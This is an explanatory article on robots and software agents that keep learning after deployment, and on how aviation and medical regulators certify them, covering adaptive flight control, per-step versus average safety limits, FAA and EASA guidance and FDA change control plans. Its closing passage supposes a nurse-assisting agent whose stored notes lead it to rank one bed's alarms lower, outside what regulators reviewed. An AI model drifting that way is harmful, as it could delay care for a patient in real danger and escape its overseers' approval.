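# Learning robots and agents in aviation, healthcare, disaster response and elder care: local adaptation within fixed safety limits

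## Learning after deployment, local conditions and fixed safety limits

Training a machine-learning system means adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well on recorded examples or in simulation. Most makers stop training before they sell the product, but some robots and software agents keep adjusting to the particular aircraft, patient or building they work with. Such local adaptation, a change in a deployed system's behaviour to suit one place, person or event, can help a machine cope with conditions its designers did not foresee. It also creates a problem for regulators, because they approve a product based on how it behaved when its maker tested it, and learning can change that behaviour. Every copy must stay within global safety limits regardless of what it has learned, such as a maximum insulin dose or a maximum force against a human body.

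### Where conditions depart from the tests

In April 2008 a scaled-down, unmanned F/A-18 lost most of its right wing in a demonstration for DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department. DARPA (2008) reports that the aircraft recovered within seconds, and that over the next few minutes its control system reconfigured itself, restored most of the original flying quality and landed the aircraft without a pilot. The report is a press release from the agency that ran the programme, and it gives no count of failed attempts. Spiller, Kracke and Autenrieb (2026) explain in *Robust Adaptive Sliding-Mode Control for Damaged Fixed-Wing UAVs* that a damaged unmanned aircraft often remains physically flyable, but an autopilot designed for the intact airframe may lose control of it.

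All patients change too, though more slowly. Royston, Ware and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in total daily dose and variability of insulin requirements*, followed 48 young people with newly diagnosed type 1 diabetes who wore automated insulin pumps. Their mean daily dose rose from 27.2 units in the first three months to 65.7 units in the last half-year of a four-year period, with most of the rise in the first 15 months. A pump fixed at the early dose would have ended up giving well under half of what these patients later received. Their daily dose also varied by about 23% from day to day. Castagna, Lepore and colleagues (2025), in *The high hourly overnight variability of insulin requirements*, found that the hourly overnight dose of 55 adults varied by more than 63% between nights (both figures are coefficients of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean). Both teams inferred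 patients' needs from what the pumps delivered, so some of the variation may come from the dosing software.

Nobody knows the conditions inside rubble well enough to test robots against them. When the Champlain Towers South apartment building in Surfside, Florida, collapsed in 2021, 98 people died, nine of them from causes other than crush injuries. Rescuers might have saved those nine if they had reached them quickly, but no one used ground robots to look for survivors. *Analysis of Interior Rubble Void Spaces at Champlain Towers South Collapse* (Rao, Choset and colleagues, 2023) suggests that this was partly because engineers had not designed such robots for the inside of a rubble pile, and earlier descriptions of rubble interiors were based on what robots had happened to encounter.

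The rubble piles used to test search robots are partly guesswork. *Development and Testing of a Vine Robot for Urban Search and Rescue* (2024) describes a soft robot that burrows through debris. Its test pile copied the proportions of real rubble (45% small pieces, 45% large, 10% thin metal) but was built from bundled bottles and acrylic sheets. *SPROUT* (2026) tested another soft robot of this type on a much more realistic pile at a rescue training site in Massachusetts, but that pile was also engineered and had many entry points.

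In an invented elder care example, a robot walks beside a frail woman and offers her an arm. Its makers tuned its pace on volunteers who walk steadily. She shuffles, stops at door sills and leans harder in the evening, and after a week in bed with influenza she walks differently again. A pace that suits the average volunteer could pull her off balance. The wing changed in an instant, but her case and that of the diabetic patients involve drift, a change over time in the conditions a system meets or in how well it performs.

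### Four kinds of adaptation

Engineers use the word "adaptive" for mechanisms that leave an assessor very different things to examine.

Parameter estimation is the most limited form of learning after deployment. The designer fixes the equations and leaves a few quantities for the system to estimate as it works. The insulin pumps in the study by Royston and colleagues start from the patient's weight and total daily dose. The software then estimates and updates the patient's sensitivity to insulin and how long a dose stays active, and it adjusts delivery every 8 to 12 minutes. An assessor can check whether these numbers are medically plausible, set a range for them and test the controller across that range.

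The controller that Spiller and colleagues propose is a close relative. It raises a few control gains (how hard it reacts to an error) when damage appears, and it comes with a proof that the aircraft stays stable as long as the damage stays within declared bounds. Reduced to a single axis, their result for a fixed gain is

k = (a + ε) / (1 − B)

where k is the gain, B the largest fraction by which damage may alter the effect of the control surfaces, a the largest remaining disturbance and ε a small margin. With B at one half, the aircraft needs twice the gain it would need with B at zero and the same disturbance. As B approaches 1 the required gain grows without limit, and past that point the proof no longer applies. So the assessor has something definite to argue about, namely whether real damage stays inside B. The team has tested the controller only in simulation.

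A system can also adapt through memory or internal state while its weights stay fixed. Kumar, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots*, describe one such scheme for walking robots. One network holds the policy, the rule that turns sensor readings into actions. A second network estimates a short list of numbers describing the robot's current conditions and passes it to the policy. In *RMA* (2021), which applied the scheme to a four-legged robot, the researchers threw a 5 kg load onto the robot's back in the middle of a run. With the network weights unchanged, entries in the list shifted, knee torque settled at a higher level and the gait roughly recovered its rhythm.

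Here an assessor has one fixed file to test and can confirm at any later date that the robot still runs it. The tests must cover sequences of events, because the same sensor reading can produce different actions depending on what came before. The numbers in the list have no names or units, so an assessor can plot them but cannot say which value is too high. Adaptation can also fail even when the file is fixed. *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) reports occasional failures in extreme settings, in tests with heavy loads and nearly locked joints.

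Some designs resemble parameter estimation only in part. In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) train a set of functions in advance. During operation, the system refits only the coefficients that combine these functions into a prediction of what will happen next. There are only a handful of coefficients, as in parameter estimation, but they don't correspond to recognisable physical quantities.

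On-device weight updating is in-service learning in the full sense, because the learned part itself changes in use. NASA flew an example on its NF-15B, a heavily modified F-15. Bosworth, in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, describes small neural networks that corrected an ordinary flight controller. When the error between the commanded and actual response passed a threshold, the software adjusted the corresponding weight until the error fell back below the threshold. The engineers set the thresholds at 120% of the errors seen in simulated manoeuvres of a healthy aircraft, and they capped the size of the weights.

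An assessor of such a system can inspect the learning rule, the thresholds and the caps, and afterwards the log. What nobody can inspect at approval is the set of weights that will fly the aircraft next year, because it does not exist yet. The NF-15B's pitch network had only seven weights, tiny by present standards. But its software ran every 0.0125 seconds, which allows up to 288,000 settings in an hour, and Bosworth reports that the adaptation kept changing as long as the manoeuvring continued. (The failure in those flights was one that the engineers simulated by altering the response of the small forward wings.)

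Central retraining moves learning from the field back to the maker, which collects data from deployed copies, trains and tests a new version, and sends it out. The assessor can run the old and new versions through the same tests and compare the results. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, expects this for each new version, according to its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, and notes that assurance work limits how often a maker can update. Central retraining can't help an aircraft whose wing breaks in mid-flight. It also adapts only loosely to local conditions, since a version that improves results across the whole fleet may still work less well for a particular patient.

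A frozen system is one whose learned parameters do not change after approval. The FAA calls this "learned AI", as opposed to "learning AI". The robot that adjusted to the 5 kg load is frozen by this definition, although its behaviour adapted within moments. A ban on in-service learning would therefore still allow this kind of adaptation.

### An average limit and a limit for every moment

Researchers who train agents by reward usually write the safety requirement as a constrained decision problem, which *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) credits to Altman's work of 1999. At each step t the agent collects a reward rₜ for doing its task and incurs a cost cₜ for harm or risk. The designer looks for the policy that will

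maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] subject to E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

E is the average over all the runs that the policy might produce, and d is the cost budget. The discount factor γ, a little below 1, gives later events less weight and may differ between rewards and costs. Discounting is mathematically convenient, but it is a strange way to count injuries. If a designer sets γ at 0.99 per day, an injury a year from now has about a fortieth of the weight of the same injury today.

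The larger difficulty is that the E denotes an average, so limiting it does not limit the risk to each person. Suppose that a maker has placed care robots in 100 homes and the regulator allows an average of 0.1 incidents per home a year, or ten across the fleet. If all ten happen in one home, the average is still 10/100 = 0.1 and the maker has met the limit. But the resident of that home lives through an incident about every five weeks, which is a hundred times the average rate the regulator allowed. A narrow corridor that the robot misjudges every time would be enough to cause this, without any bad luck.

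*Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) traces the same gap to averaging over starting states, which lets a policy remain unsafe in some of them. On that analysis, replacing the mean cost with a percentile does not close the gap if the percentile is still averaged over runs. In-service learning makes the gap matter more, because each copy acquires its own behaviour and the fleet average may not describe any of them. Kwon and colleagues adopt a somewhat stricter limit, which applies to the long-run average cost under each setting of the hidden conditions. In the example, each home would have to meet the limit, and the home with ten incidents would fail. A home could still meet it despite one terrible afternoon if the rest of the year went well.

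The alternative is to limit cost at every step. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) requires the policy to satisfy cₜ ≤ w for every t, where cₜ is the cost at step t and w is the largest cost allowed at any one step. Its example is a robot that holds a glass and may let go only when the glass stands on a stable surface. Dropping the glass even once breaks the limit, no matter how many times the robot has released it correctly. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) similarly distinguishes the ordinary problem, which restricts expected performance, from the stricter one, which restricts each individual run.

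Strict safety limits have drawbacks, especially for machines that learn after deployment. Zhao and colleagues distinguish methods that become safe once learning has settled from methods that stay safe throughout. The first kind penalises violations but lets the agent make some while it learns, which is harmless in a simulator but can harm people in a home. The second kind either confines the agent to a region the designer already knows is safe, which requires a lot of prior knowledge, or starts from a safe policy and gives the agent more freedom only as evidence comes in, which slows exploration. Prior knowledge is scarce for rescuers at a collapsed building and for the autopilot of a damaged aircraft.

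A designer can guarantee that a robot's arm never pushes with more than a set force, but not that an elderly woman will never fall, since she may fall for reasons unrelated to the robot. Limits that apply at every moment therefore suit quantities the machine controls, such as force, speed or dose. For outcomes such as falls or deaths, a regulator can usually only limit the rate. A workable rulebook needs both kinds of limit and has to state whether each rate applies to the fleet or to each person. A single force limit may not suit every person and situation, especially in elder care.

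### What approval rests on

Certification is an authority's formal finding that a product meets its safety requirements. For aircraft equipment, the designer must show that a system performs its intended function and that the risk from any failure stays acceptable. The proof must be more rigorous when the possible consequences are worse, and these are ranked in five classes from "no safety effect" to "catastrophic".

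In many fields the developer writes a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the walking robot, the top claim might be that it will not knock a resident over. Narrower claims would support this, such as that the motor cannot exceed a certain force and that the sensors detect a stumble in time, and each would have its own tests. The argument holds only within the operational domain, the conditions in which the authority has approved the system to work, such as level floors, one resident and no stairs.

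With conventional software, engineers can trace each requirement to the part that fulfils it and work out which tests to repeat after a change. The FAA points out that they can't do this with a trained network, because nobody can trace the simple arithmetic done by its thousands of weights to a requirement. Engineers then rely largely on evidence of how the whole network behaves, and changing some of its weights puts all of that evidence in question.

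If version A of the robot completes 3,000 assisted walks without causing a fall, its maker can claim with 95% confidence that it causes fewer than about one fall per thousand walks, provided that future walks resemble the tested ones. To claim the same for version B, the maker must also assume that B differs from A in no way that affects falls, and the 3,000 walks do not support that assumption. If the robot learns separately in each of 100 homes, 30 walks without a fall in one home support only a claim of fewer than about one fall per ten walks in that home.

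*Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026), which looks back on NASA's adaptive flights, lists unpredictable control behaviour in unexpected flight and fault conditions among the difficulties. NASA's next project, begun in 2009, made verification of adaptive controllers one of its main aims. Some parts of a safety case stay valid whatever the network has learned, such as a bench test of the motor's greatest force or a cap that the learning software cannot alter. An assessor needs to know less about the network's weights when more of the safety case rests on such parts.

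Test evidence for a frozen system also goes out of date eventually, because the patient, the building or the aircraft changes while the system stays the same. For example, a test from the first month after diagnosis is little help to a doctor judging the same fixed dose three years later.

### Four answers and what divides them

The simplest approach is to stop all learning before approval and put every later version through assurance again, and aviation has gone furthest with it. Medical regulators have developed another approach, in which the maker submits a plan with the product that states which changes it may make later and how it will test each one. Control engineers propose letting the system learn while a run-time guard, a separately verified component, overrides unsafe actions. Disaster response mostly leaves adaptation to the people on the scene. In the deployment that *Lessons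 from the Field* (2026) describes, a member of the crisis team guided a robot's operators through a damaged industrial building and helped them find the right valve.

Supporters of these answers disagree about whether anyone can write down the safety limits in advance, which both a change plan and a guard depend on. They also disagree about how much learning in service improves on a well-designed fixed system, and therefore how much risk it could justify. If one copy among thousands learns something dangerous, someone also has to notice, and it has to be clear who is responsible for the harm.

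## The case for stopping all learning before approval, as aviation does

Aircraft makers that use machine learning train a system on the ground, stop the training and seek approval for the resulting version. To improve it later, they train a new version on the ground and show again that it is safe. An authority normally judges software by what it knows of how engineers designed it and by how it has performed. Machine learning already removes much of the design evidence. Defenders of stopping learning before approval can argue that if the system also keeps learning in flight, its performance record comes from earlier versions, which leaves the authority little to judge by.

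### Tracing requirements to code

Makers of airborne equipment follow engineering standards such as SAE International's ARP4754, which covers the development of aircraft and their systems, and DO-178C, which covers software. The European standards body EUROCAE issues DO-178C as ED-12C. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that these standards assume people specify a system's behaviour explicitly, trace it through the design and confirm it with repeatable tests.

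In a simple invented example, one requirement for the whole aircraft is that the crew must know promptly when they have left their assigned altitude. System engineers turn this into a requirement to sound a tone when the aircraft strays more than 200 feet from the altitude the pilot selected. Programmers turn that into a line or two of code comparing two numbers. An assessor can trace any requirement to the code that fulfils it, and any line of code back to the requirement that justifies it. A line with no requirement behind it is suspect because it may do something nobody asked for.

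Testers then try deviations of 199, 200 and 201 feet. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* lists equipment failures, invalid inputs and degraded sensor data among the other conditions they test. Finally, they measure structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests have run. If no test reaches a piece of code, either a test is missing or the code performs a function that should not be there. How much of this work the maker must do depends on the development assurance level, which runs from A, for failures that could be catastrophic, to E, for those with no effect on safety.

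Now suppose a maker trains a neural network to find the runway in a camera image. The requirements for the aircraft and the system look much as before. But no engineer wrote that weight number 4,312 should be 0.27, and nobody can say which requirement the network would fail if that weight were 0.31. The FAA concludes in its 2024 roadmap that the trained network takes the place of the lowest-level requirements. Engineers can still show that the aircraft's computer carries out the network's arithmetic correctly, which the agency regards as entirely traditional work, but tracing cannot show them that this is the right arithmetic for finding runways.

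Structural coverage also fails for neural networks. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test image can produce 100% coverage. The standard analysis in which engineers list the ways a part could fail and work out the consequences fails as well. The FAA warns that engineers may be unable to identify a network's abnormal behaviour in advance.

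### Three billion hours

One might hope to make up for the lost trace with more testing. If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for T hours without a failure is e^(−λT). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, a tester needs enough failure-free hours to bring that chance down to 5%:

e^(−λT) ≤ 0.05, so T ≥ ln(20) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

Engineers commonly use a target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours for airliner systems. Testing a system against that target takes about three billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year would need 1,000 years to complete the test, and a single failure would raise the total to about 4.7 billion hours. Simulated hours cost much less, but the claim that the system meets the target then depends on the simulator matching real flight in every respect that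 affects failures this rare.

Nobody can therefore establish such a rate by testing alone. Engineers rely on duplicate equipment and design evidence, and for conventional software the trace supplies much of that evidence. Testing can establish the rates allowed for less serious failures. For a target of one failure per 100,000 hours, 300,000 failure-free hours are enough, and 100 aircraft could fly them in a year. This is one good reason to try machine learning first in functions whose failure does little harm.

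As with the two versions of the walking robot, the hours count for changed software only if the change does not affect dangerous failures. A maker may be able to show this for traced code, for instance because the change affects only the colour of a display. It usually can't for a network, because altering a few weights may change the output for inputs that have nothing obvious in common.

Learning in flight would make this worse, since each copy would have only its own record, like the robots that learn separately in 100 homes. An airliner's 3,000 hours in a year would then be enough to support a claim of a failure rate no lower than one per thousand hours.

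Identical copies share every fault, so an image that causes an error in one aircraft will cause the same error across the fleet. Freezing the system makes such faults repeatable, though it doesn't remove them. An investigator can load the version that was flying, feed it the recorded inputs and reproduce the mistake. Once engineers have a correction, they can install it on every aircraft. If the system has learned in flight, the investigator needs its exact weights at the moment of the accident, and the correction may not suit copies that have since learned something else.

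### What the FAA says about learned and learning AI

The FAA's roadmap does not forbid learning in operation. The agency treats it as a separate problem and puts it off.

The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for "learned AI" because they apply to any technology. It considers the detailed guidance on how to comply with them inadequate and wants new methods.

The FAA says that nobody can qualify each version of a "learning AI" system, so assurance would have to cover the learning process itself or operate alongside the system in service. It sees a risk that a system will adapt in a way that worsens its performance and so weakens the original safety finding. The system may also learn something anomalous, inaccurate or true only of one situation. The agency says such systems may need new regulations and mentions active performance monitoring and recurrent certification as possibilities.

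In July 2024 the agency estimated that regulators might agree on methods for highly critical learned systems in three to five years. It gave work on learning systems a lower priority and expected it to remain at the "discovery" stage for more than three years, until at least mid-2027. The agency is more relaxed about learning in systems away from the flight controls. The roadmap describes maintenance software that compares a real component with a computer model of it, and the agency expects this to work particularly well if the software can learn over time. This may be because a mechanic can inspect the part before anyone relies on the software's advice to fly.

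Meanwhile, the FAA approves applications case by case. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one from Collins Aerospace, a function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins chose a function at assurance level D, the second lowest, and replaced its slow conventional algorithm with a small neural network. Collins gave the FAA test results and described the network, its operational domain, and its training data and process. The two sides then agreed in writing on what evidence would show compliance. The FAA did not relax the assurance requirements even though the network was only one component of a larger system.

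Cofer works for Collins, so this is the applicant's own account, and an agreement about evidence does not yet show how the network performs in service. The case was also unusually easy because the network imitates a known algorithm, which lets engineers calculate the right answer for any test. They have no formula for the right answer when a camera views a runway in fog.

### Learning assurance in Europe

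The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) started with general guidance, leaving individual products for later. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, proposes "learning assurance" to extend the traditional methods. EASA defines this as planned, systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The trained part must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance and must generalise, which means performing well on inputs that were not in its training data.

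Most of the scrutiny therefore moves from the code to the data. Assessors ask where the images came from, whether they cover the whole operational domain, whether the labels are right, and how the network performs on images that the developers kept apart from training. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA also wants a numerical bound on how well the network generalises. A textbook inequality shows what such a bound involves:

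true error rate ≤ observed error rate + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

Here n is the number of independent test images and δ is the chance that the bound is wrong. If a network makes mistakes on 0.5% of 10,000 test images and δ is 0.05, the square root is about 1.2 percentage points, so the true error rate is at most about 1.7%. This bound is valid only if the test images resemble the images the network will process in service and the network in service is the one that was tested. Drift makes the images in service less like the test images, whether or not the network is frozen. Learning in service also changes the network, so it is no longer the one that was tested.

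An error bound of 1.7% per image is also far from one failure in a billion hours, even allowing for the many images in each approach and the other equipment on board. EASA says it is starting at the lower levels because operating experience is limited and methods for the highest levels are not yet established. At first it will not accept any machine-learning component that contains anything at level A or B. For unsupervised learning, in which the training data have no correct answers attached, it will accept only level D. It plans to revisit these limits as experience accumulates.

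Bezzecchi and colleagues report that, under EASA's guidance, training takes place offline, not during operation. The assurance covers a static model under configuration control, meaning the maker records exactly which version is installed. Even moving an unchanged network to a different on-board computer calls for an analysis of which parts of the assurance the maker must repeat.

EASA has begun to turn this guidance into rules. In November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which it presents as detailed specifications in response to the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that the proposal covers systems that assist people or work cooperatively with them. The public could comment until March 2026. As of September, EASA had not yet published its responses or a second proposal, which will apply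 the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

In June 2026 EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper for comment. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge. It also covers "advanced automation", in which the human user may supervise from a distance or be absent. Reinforcement learning is only a way of training, so its inclusion need not be a first step towards learning in flight. A maker can let a system practise a million landings in a simulator and then freeze it. Neither EASA's announcement of this paper nor its summary of the November proposal mentions learning in operation.

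### The draft industry standard

The industry's draft standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324, rules out learning in service more plainly than either agency does. A joint committee of manufacturers, authorities and universities has worked on the subject since 2019. In SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft to an FAA meeting, the committee limits the first issue to "non-adaptive" machine learning trained offline on labelled examples. It lists preventing online learning as one of the ways the standard limits risk.

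A maker must first assess the hazards, and it cannot use the draft standard if the assessment calls for a level above C. For air traffic control software, which has its own scales, the draft allows one level higher than EASA said it would accept at first. In the committee's view, a deployed model is software, and it is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. This view does not provide for a network that was correct when it was approved but has changed since.

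Publication of ED-324 has taken longer than planned. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) then invited public comments from August until mid-September. The committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication for June, although the working group's EUROCAE page has also shown a target of 31 December 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published in June 2026, still lists ED-324 as in development. A later issue of the standard is to add reinforcement learning.

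The delay matters to EASA, which wants the standard in time to support its rulemaking. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA thinks the draft focuses too much on how developers build a model and too little on the model installed in the aircraft. It wants each applicant to set requirements for measurable properties and show that the deployed system meets them. These properties include the expected error, the statistical confidence in the output and how much the output changes when the input changes slightly.

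This dispute matters for learning in service. If approval depends on measurements of the deployed model, the first change to its weights makes them out of date. A standard built around the development process might in principle cover a system that keeps learning, because the process continues after the weights change. But on the ground, that process relies on people to check the data before training and test the result before release, and nobody does either in flight. Someone would have to automate those checks and then prove that the automation works.

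### A survey of aviation professionals

EASA has also surveyed people who work in aviation about which uses of AI they would accept. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports in a short background note that 66.7% of respondents rejected at least one of the survey's scenarios. Respondents worried about the limits of AI performance, data protection, accountability and safety, and called for strong regulation. A Romanian news report, Money.ro's *Putem avea încredere în zborurile de pasageri asistate de inteligența artificială?*, dates the survey to 2024 and 2025 and says that the professionals accepted AI for analysis and assistance but wanted clear rules on responsibility and the power to intervene.

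The two-thirds figure may suggest more opposition than there is. If 80% of people accepted each of five scenarios, independently of the others, about 67% (1 − 0.8⁵) would still reject at least one. Neither account gives the number of respondents or explains how EASA chose them, so the result may not represent the profession. The accounts also report no question about systems that keep learning. The survey therefore supports the regulators' general caution, but it is not evidence that professionals would accept a frozen system and refuse a learning one.

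EASA planned to ask the general public about five scenarios in 2026, including automatic drone landings and aircraft that taxi by themselves. Money.ro reports that the answers will not decide whether any system gets approval.

### Drift, monitoring and controlled updates

A frozen system can still perform worse when its surroundings change. If airports replace their approach lights with a type that is rare in the training images, a runway detector may become less accurate even though its weights have not changed. The strongest argument for freezing is that the evidence gathered for approval still applies to the system in use, but this holds only while the surroundings stay roughly as they were.

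Before approval, the FAA requires the developer to consider the range of conditions the product may face over its whole life. If conditions later move outside that range, the agency would deal with the problem through its continued operational safety programme, as it does for conventional equipment. Developers can collect data in service to find out quickly where a system falls short and how urgently it needs correcting, and to train the next version.

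EASA likewise wants AI systems to record data for continuous safety monitoring and accident investigation. In September 2026 EASA (2026) advised aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific to ask every applicant how it would detect and manage drift, declining performance and unexpected behaviour after deployment, though drift is difficult to detect in practice.

Monitoring followed by a controlled update is a reasonable answer to slow drift, but errors accumulate until the update is approved. Suppose a fleet makes a million approaches every quarter, and new lighting raises the runway detector's miss rate by one per 10,000 approaches each quarter. The extra misses come to 100 in the first quarter, 200 in the second, 300 in the third and 400 in the fourth. If it takes a year to notice the trend, retrain the network and approve the new version, the fleet will have had 1,000 extra misses. Shortening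 the assurance work by one quarter would have avoided 400 of them.

Whether that is tolerable depends mostly on the consequences of a miss. If the detector only advises a pilot who can see the runway, 1,000 misses are a nuisance, and few people would risk an unpredictable change in the software to avoid them. If the aircraft lands itself, the misses could be fatal, but so could an error the detector learned in service. Supporters of learning in service have to show that it would prevent more misses than it caused and would not introduce a rarer, worse error. For functions at level C or D, the gain is probably too small to justify the effort, and for those at A and B, there is not yet an accepted method even for frozen networks.

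An aircraft that loses most of a wing can't wait for an update. A frozen network can still adjust through its memory, as the robot with the 5 kg load did, and designers can train it in advance on many kinds of damage. But they have to anticipate that damage or something like it. Airliner makers can foresee far more than the builder of a rescue robot can, because airliners fly between surveyed runways under published procedures.

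The cost of approval also affects how often manufacturers will update their systems. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that if the American and European authorities do not agree on a common process, manufacturers may have to do the certification work twice, and the extra cost could delay systems that would improve safety or make them uneconomic. Bezzecchi and both colleagues work for manufacturers that would benefit from a single process, but the concern is plausible, and it applies to updates as well as first approvals. A manufacturer facing two full reviews for every new version has a reason to hold back improvements, release them together and leave an ageing network in service for longer.

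The FAA says that future assurance methods should require work in proportion to the revision, so that a small change would need less evidence than a new product. In 2024 it had no such method for neural networks.

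## The case for approving a range of changes in advance, as medicine does

In the United States, the maker of a medical device can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve later changes along with the device itself. To do so, it submits what the FDA calls a predetermined change control plan. Once the agency has accepted the plan, the maker can carry out the changes in it without asking again.

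The main argument for change plans is that repeated reviews keep improvements from patients. A hospital that buys new scanners or starts admitting older patients may need a retrained model within months, but the model's maker may decide that a small improvement doesn't justify a new application. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, warns that regulation without such plans could create bottlenecks and delay useful improvements. The international forum of device regulators, IMDRF (2025), gives much the same reason in a proposed document on change plans.

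Change plans also offer a way to match the amount of evidence to the size of a change, which the FAA said aviation lacked in 2024. The maker and the regulator agree on the test for each kind of change before anyone knows how the new version performs. This makes it harder for the maker to pick a test that the new version happens to pass.

### What a change plan contains

The FDA accepted some change plans before any law mentioned them. Congress gave them an explicit legal basis in December 2022, in section 515C of the device statute. Under this section, a maker needs no new application for a change that is consistent with an approved plan. The device must also be safe and effective even if none of the planned changes are made.

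The statute specifies little about what a plan must contain, and the details are in guidance that is not binding. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts. FDA reissued the guidance on 18 August 2025, according to National Law Review, and the summary of the 2025 version lists the same three parts. The new version also has a decision flowchart and example scenarios, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025).

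The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change and the reason for it. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. It says three types may be suitable: better performance after retraining on new data of the same kind, new sources of input such as another model of scanner, and use in a specific subgroup of the patients for whom it authorised the device. Every change must keep the device within its intended use.

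The second part, the modification protocol, covers how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and deliver the update. The maker must keep the test data away from the developers and set the pass mark in advance. If a new version fails and the maker cannot trace the failure to a cause outside the plan, the maker records the failure and does not release the version.

In the third part, the impact assessment, the maker compares the unchanged device with versions that each include one of the changes, and sets out the benefits and risks. The maker also considers how the changes affect one another and what all of them would do together.

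If a maker departs from its plan, the FDA says the device would generally be "adulterated and misbranded", which allows the agency to seek a seizure or an injunction. If the maker and the FDA cannot agree on a plan during the review, the FDA may still authorise the device once the maker withdraws the plan.

### An example with ventilator settings

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that recommends ventilator settings, which a nurse or doctor then enters. When the maker applied for approval, it had too little data on patients with a particular condition, so its plan included retraining the model for them later. The aim was to reduce the variability of the volume of air per breath and per minute to within ±x% at different sites. The FDA doesn't specify x, but it says elsewhere in its examples that a real plan should contain specific criteria whenever possible.

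After the device goes on sale, the maker gathers data on these patients, retrains the model and tests it as the protocol requires. It checks the new recommendations against what happened to patients, including adverse events that wrong settings can cause. The new version meets the protocol's acceptance criteria, so the maker installs it, but only at the sites it applies to. The maker also updates the labelling to explain how the model takes account of local experience. It records the change in its quality system and does not submit a new application.

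In a second version of the example, the maker retrains the model but has to use a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. A reference standard is the method for establishing the right answer in each test case. The change was in the plan, but the maker did not test it in the agreed way, so the maker must submit a new application. The example makes no exception for a better reference standard.

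The rule also applies to improvements. In another example, the maker of a patient monitor retrains its model to detect more emergencies. The new model detects no more emergencies than the old one, but it can also predict them. The plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the maker cannot advertise or release this ability without a new application.

In the ventilator example, a clinician stands between the software and the patient, and the manufacturer's employees decide whether to release each version. A robot that learns in someone's home may have neither safeguard.

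### Automatic updates and changes at one site

The FDA's guidance also covers devices whose software updates the model automatically, which the agency calls "continuous learning". A member of its staff confirmed this in January 2025 in a webinar, for which FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025) is the transcript. The commitment is cautious. The FDA says it "will consider" such plans, recognises that they are more complex, and urges makers to discuss them with the agency before they apply. It suggests that makers set "guardrails" to define the range of automatic updates. For the ventilator software, a guardrail might be that no update may move the recommended volume per breath by more than 5% from what the authorised version would recommend for the same patient. (The FDA gives no such figure.)

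An automatic update still has to go through the protocol. Software would have to choose the new data, establish the right answer for each case, retrain the model, test it on unseen cases, and release or reject it. Most of these steps are easy to automate. Establishing the right answer is harder and often takes time. A glucose sensor shows within an hour or so whether an insulin pump gave too large a dose, but a program that looks for cancer in a scan may have to wait weeks for a biopsy. Automatic updates therefore cannot come faster than reliable answers do, unless the maker accepts another program's predictions as answers.

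The FDA also asks whether a change will be a "global" adaptation, which is the same for every device on the market, or a "local" one, which differs by hospital or patient. The plan should state which local conditions would justify a local adaptation. The maker should also say how often it expects to make changes and use the labelling to tell users about changes specific to their site.

As with the walking robots in 100 homes, local changes leave fewer test cases for each site. Suppose a hospital retrains its patient monitor and tries it on 100 recorded emergencies, of which it detects 90. The usual 95% margin of error is

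1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) ≈ 0.06

or six percentage points either way. If the plan allows a loss of no more than two points, this test is far too small to show that the hospital's version meets it.

A maker could instead test the retraining procedure. Suppose it runs the procedure at 20 hospitals, and the new version is at least as good as the old one at all of them. If these hospitals are a fair sample and each result is reliable, the maker can say with 95% confidence that the procedure produces a worse version at fewer than about 14% of hospitals (1 − 0.05^(1/20)). The FAA thought each new version of a learning system might need approval, but a test like this is one way to approve the learning process instead. However, 14% is still one hospital in seven, and reducing the figure to 1% would require about 300 hospitals without a single failure.

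### Does an agent's memory count as a change?

The 2024 guidance is mostly about retraining, and it does not address systems that adapt through stored memory while their weights stay the same. This could soon matter more, because a software agent built on a language model can keep notes from one task and consult them in later ones. For example, an agent that helps nurses prioritise alarms might note, after three weeks on a ward, that the sensor on bed 4 often comes loose, and start ranking alarms from that bed lower. Its model file would be identical to the one the FDA reviewed, but its behaviour would have changed, and a patient in real danger in bed 4 might wait longer for help.

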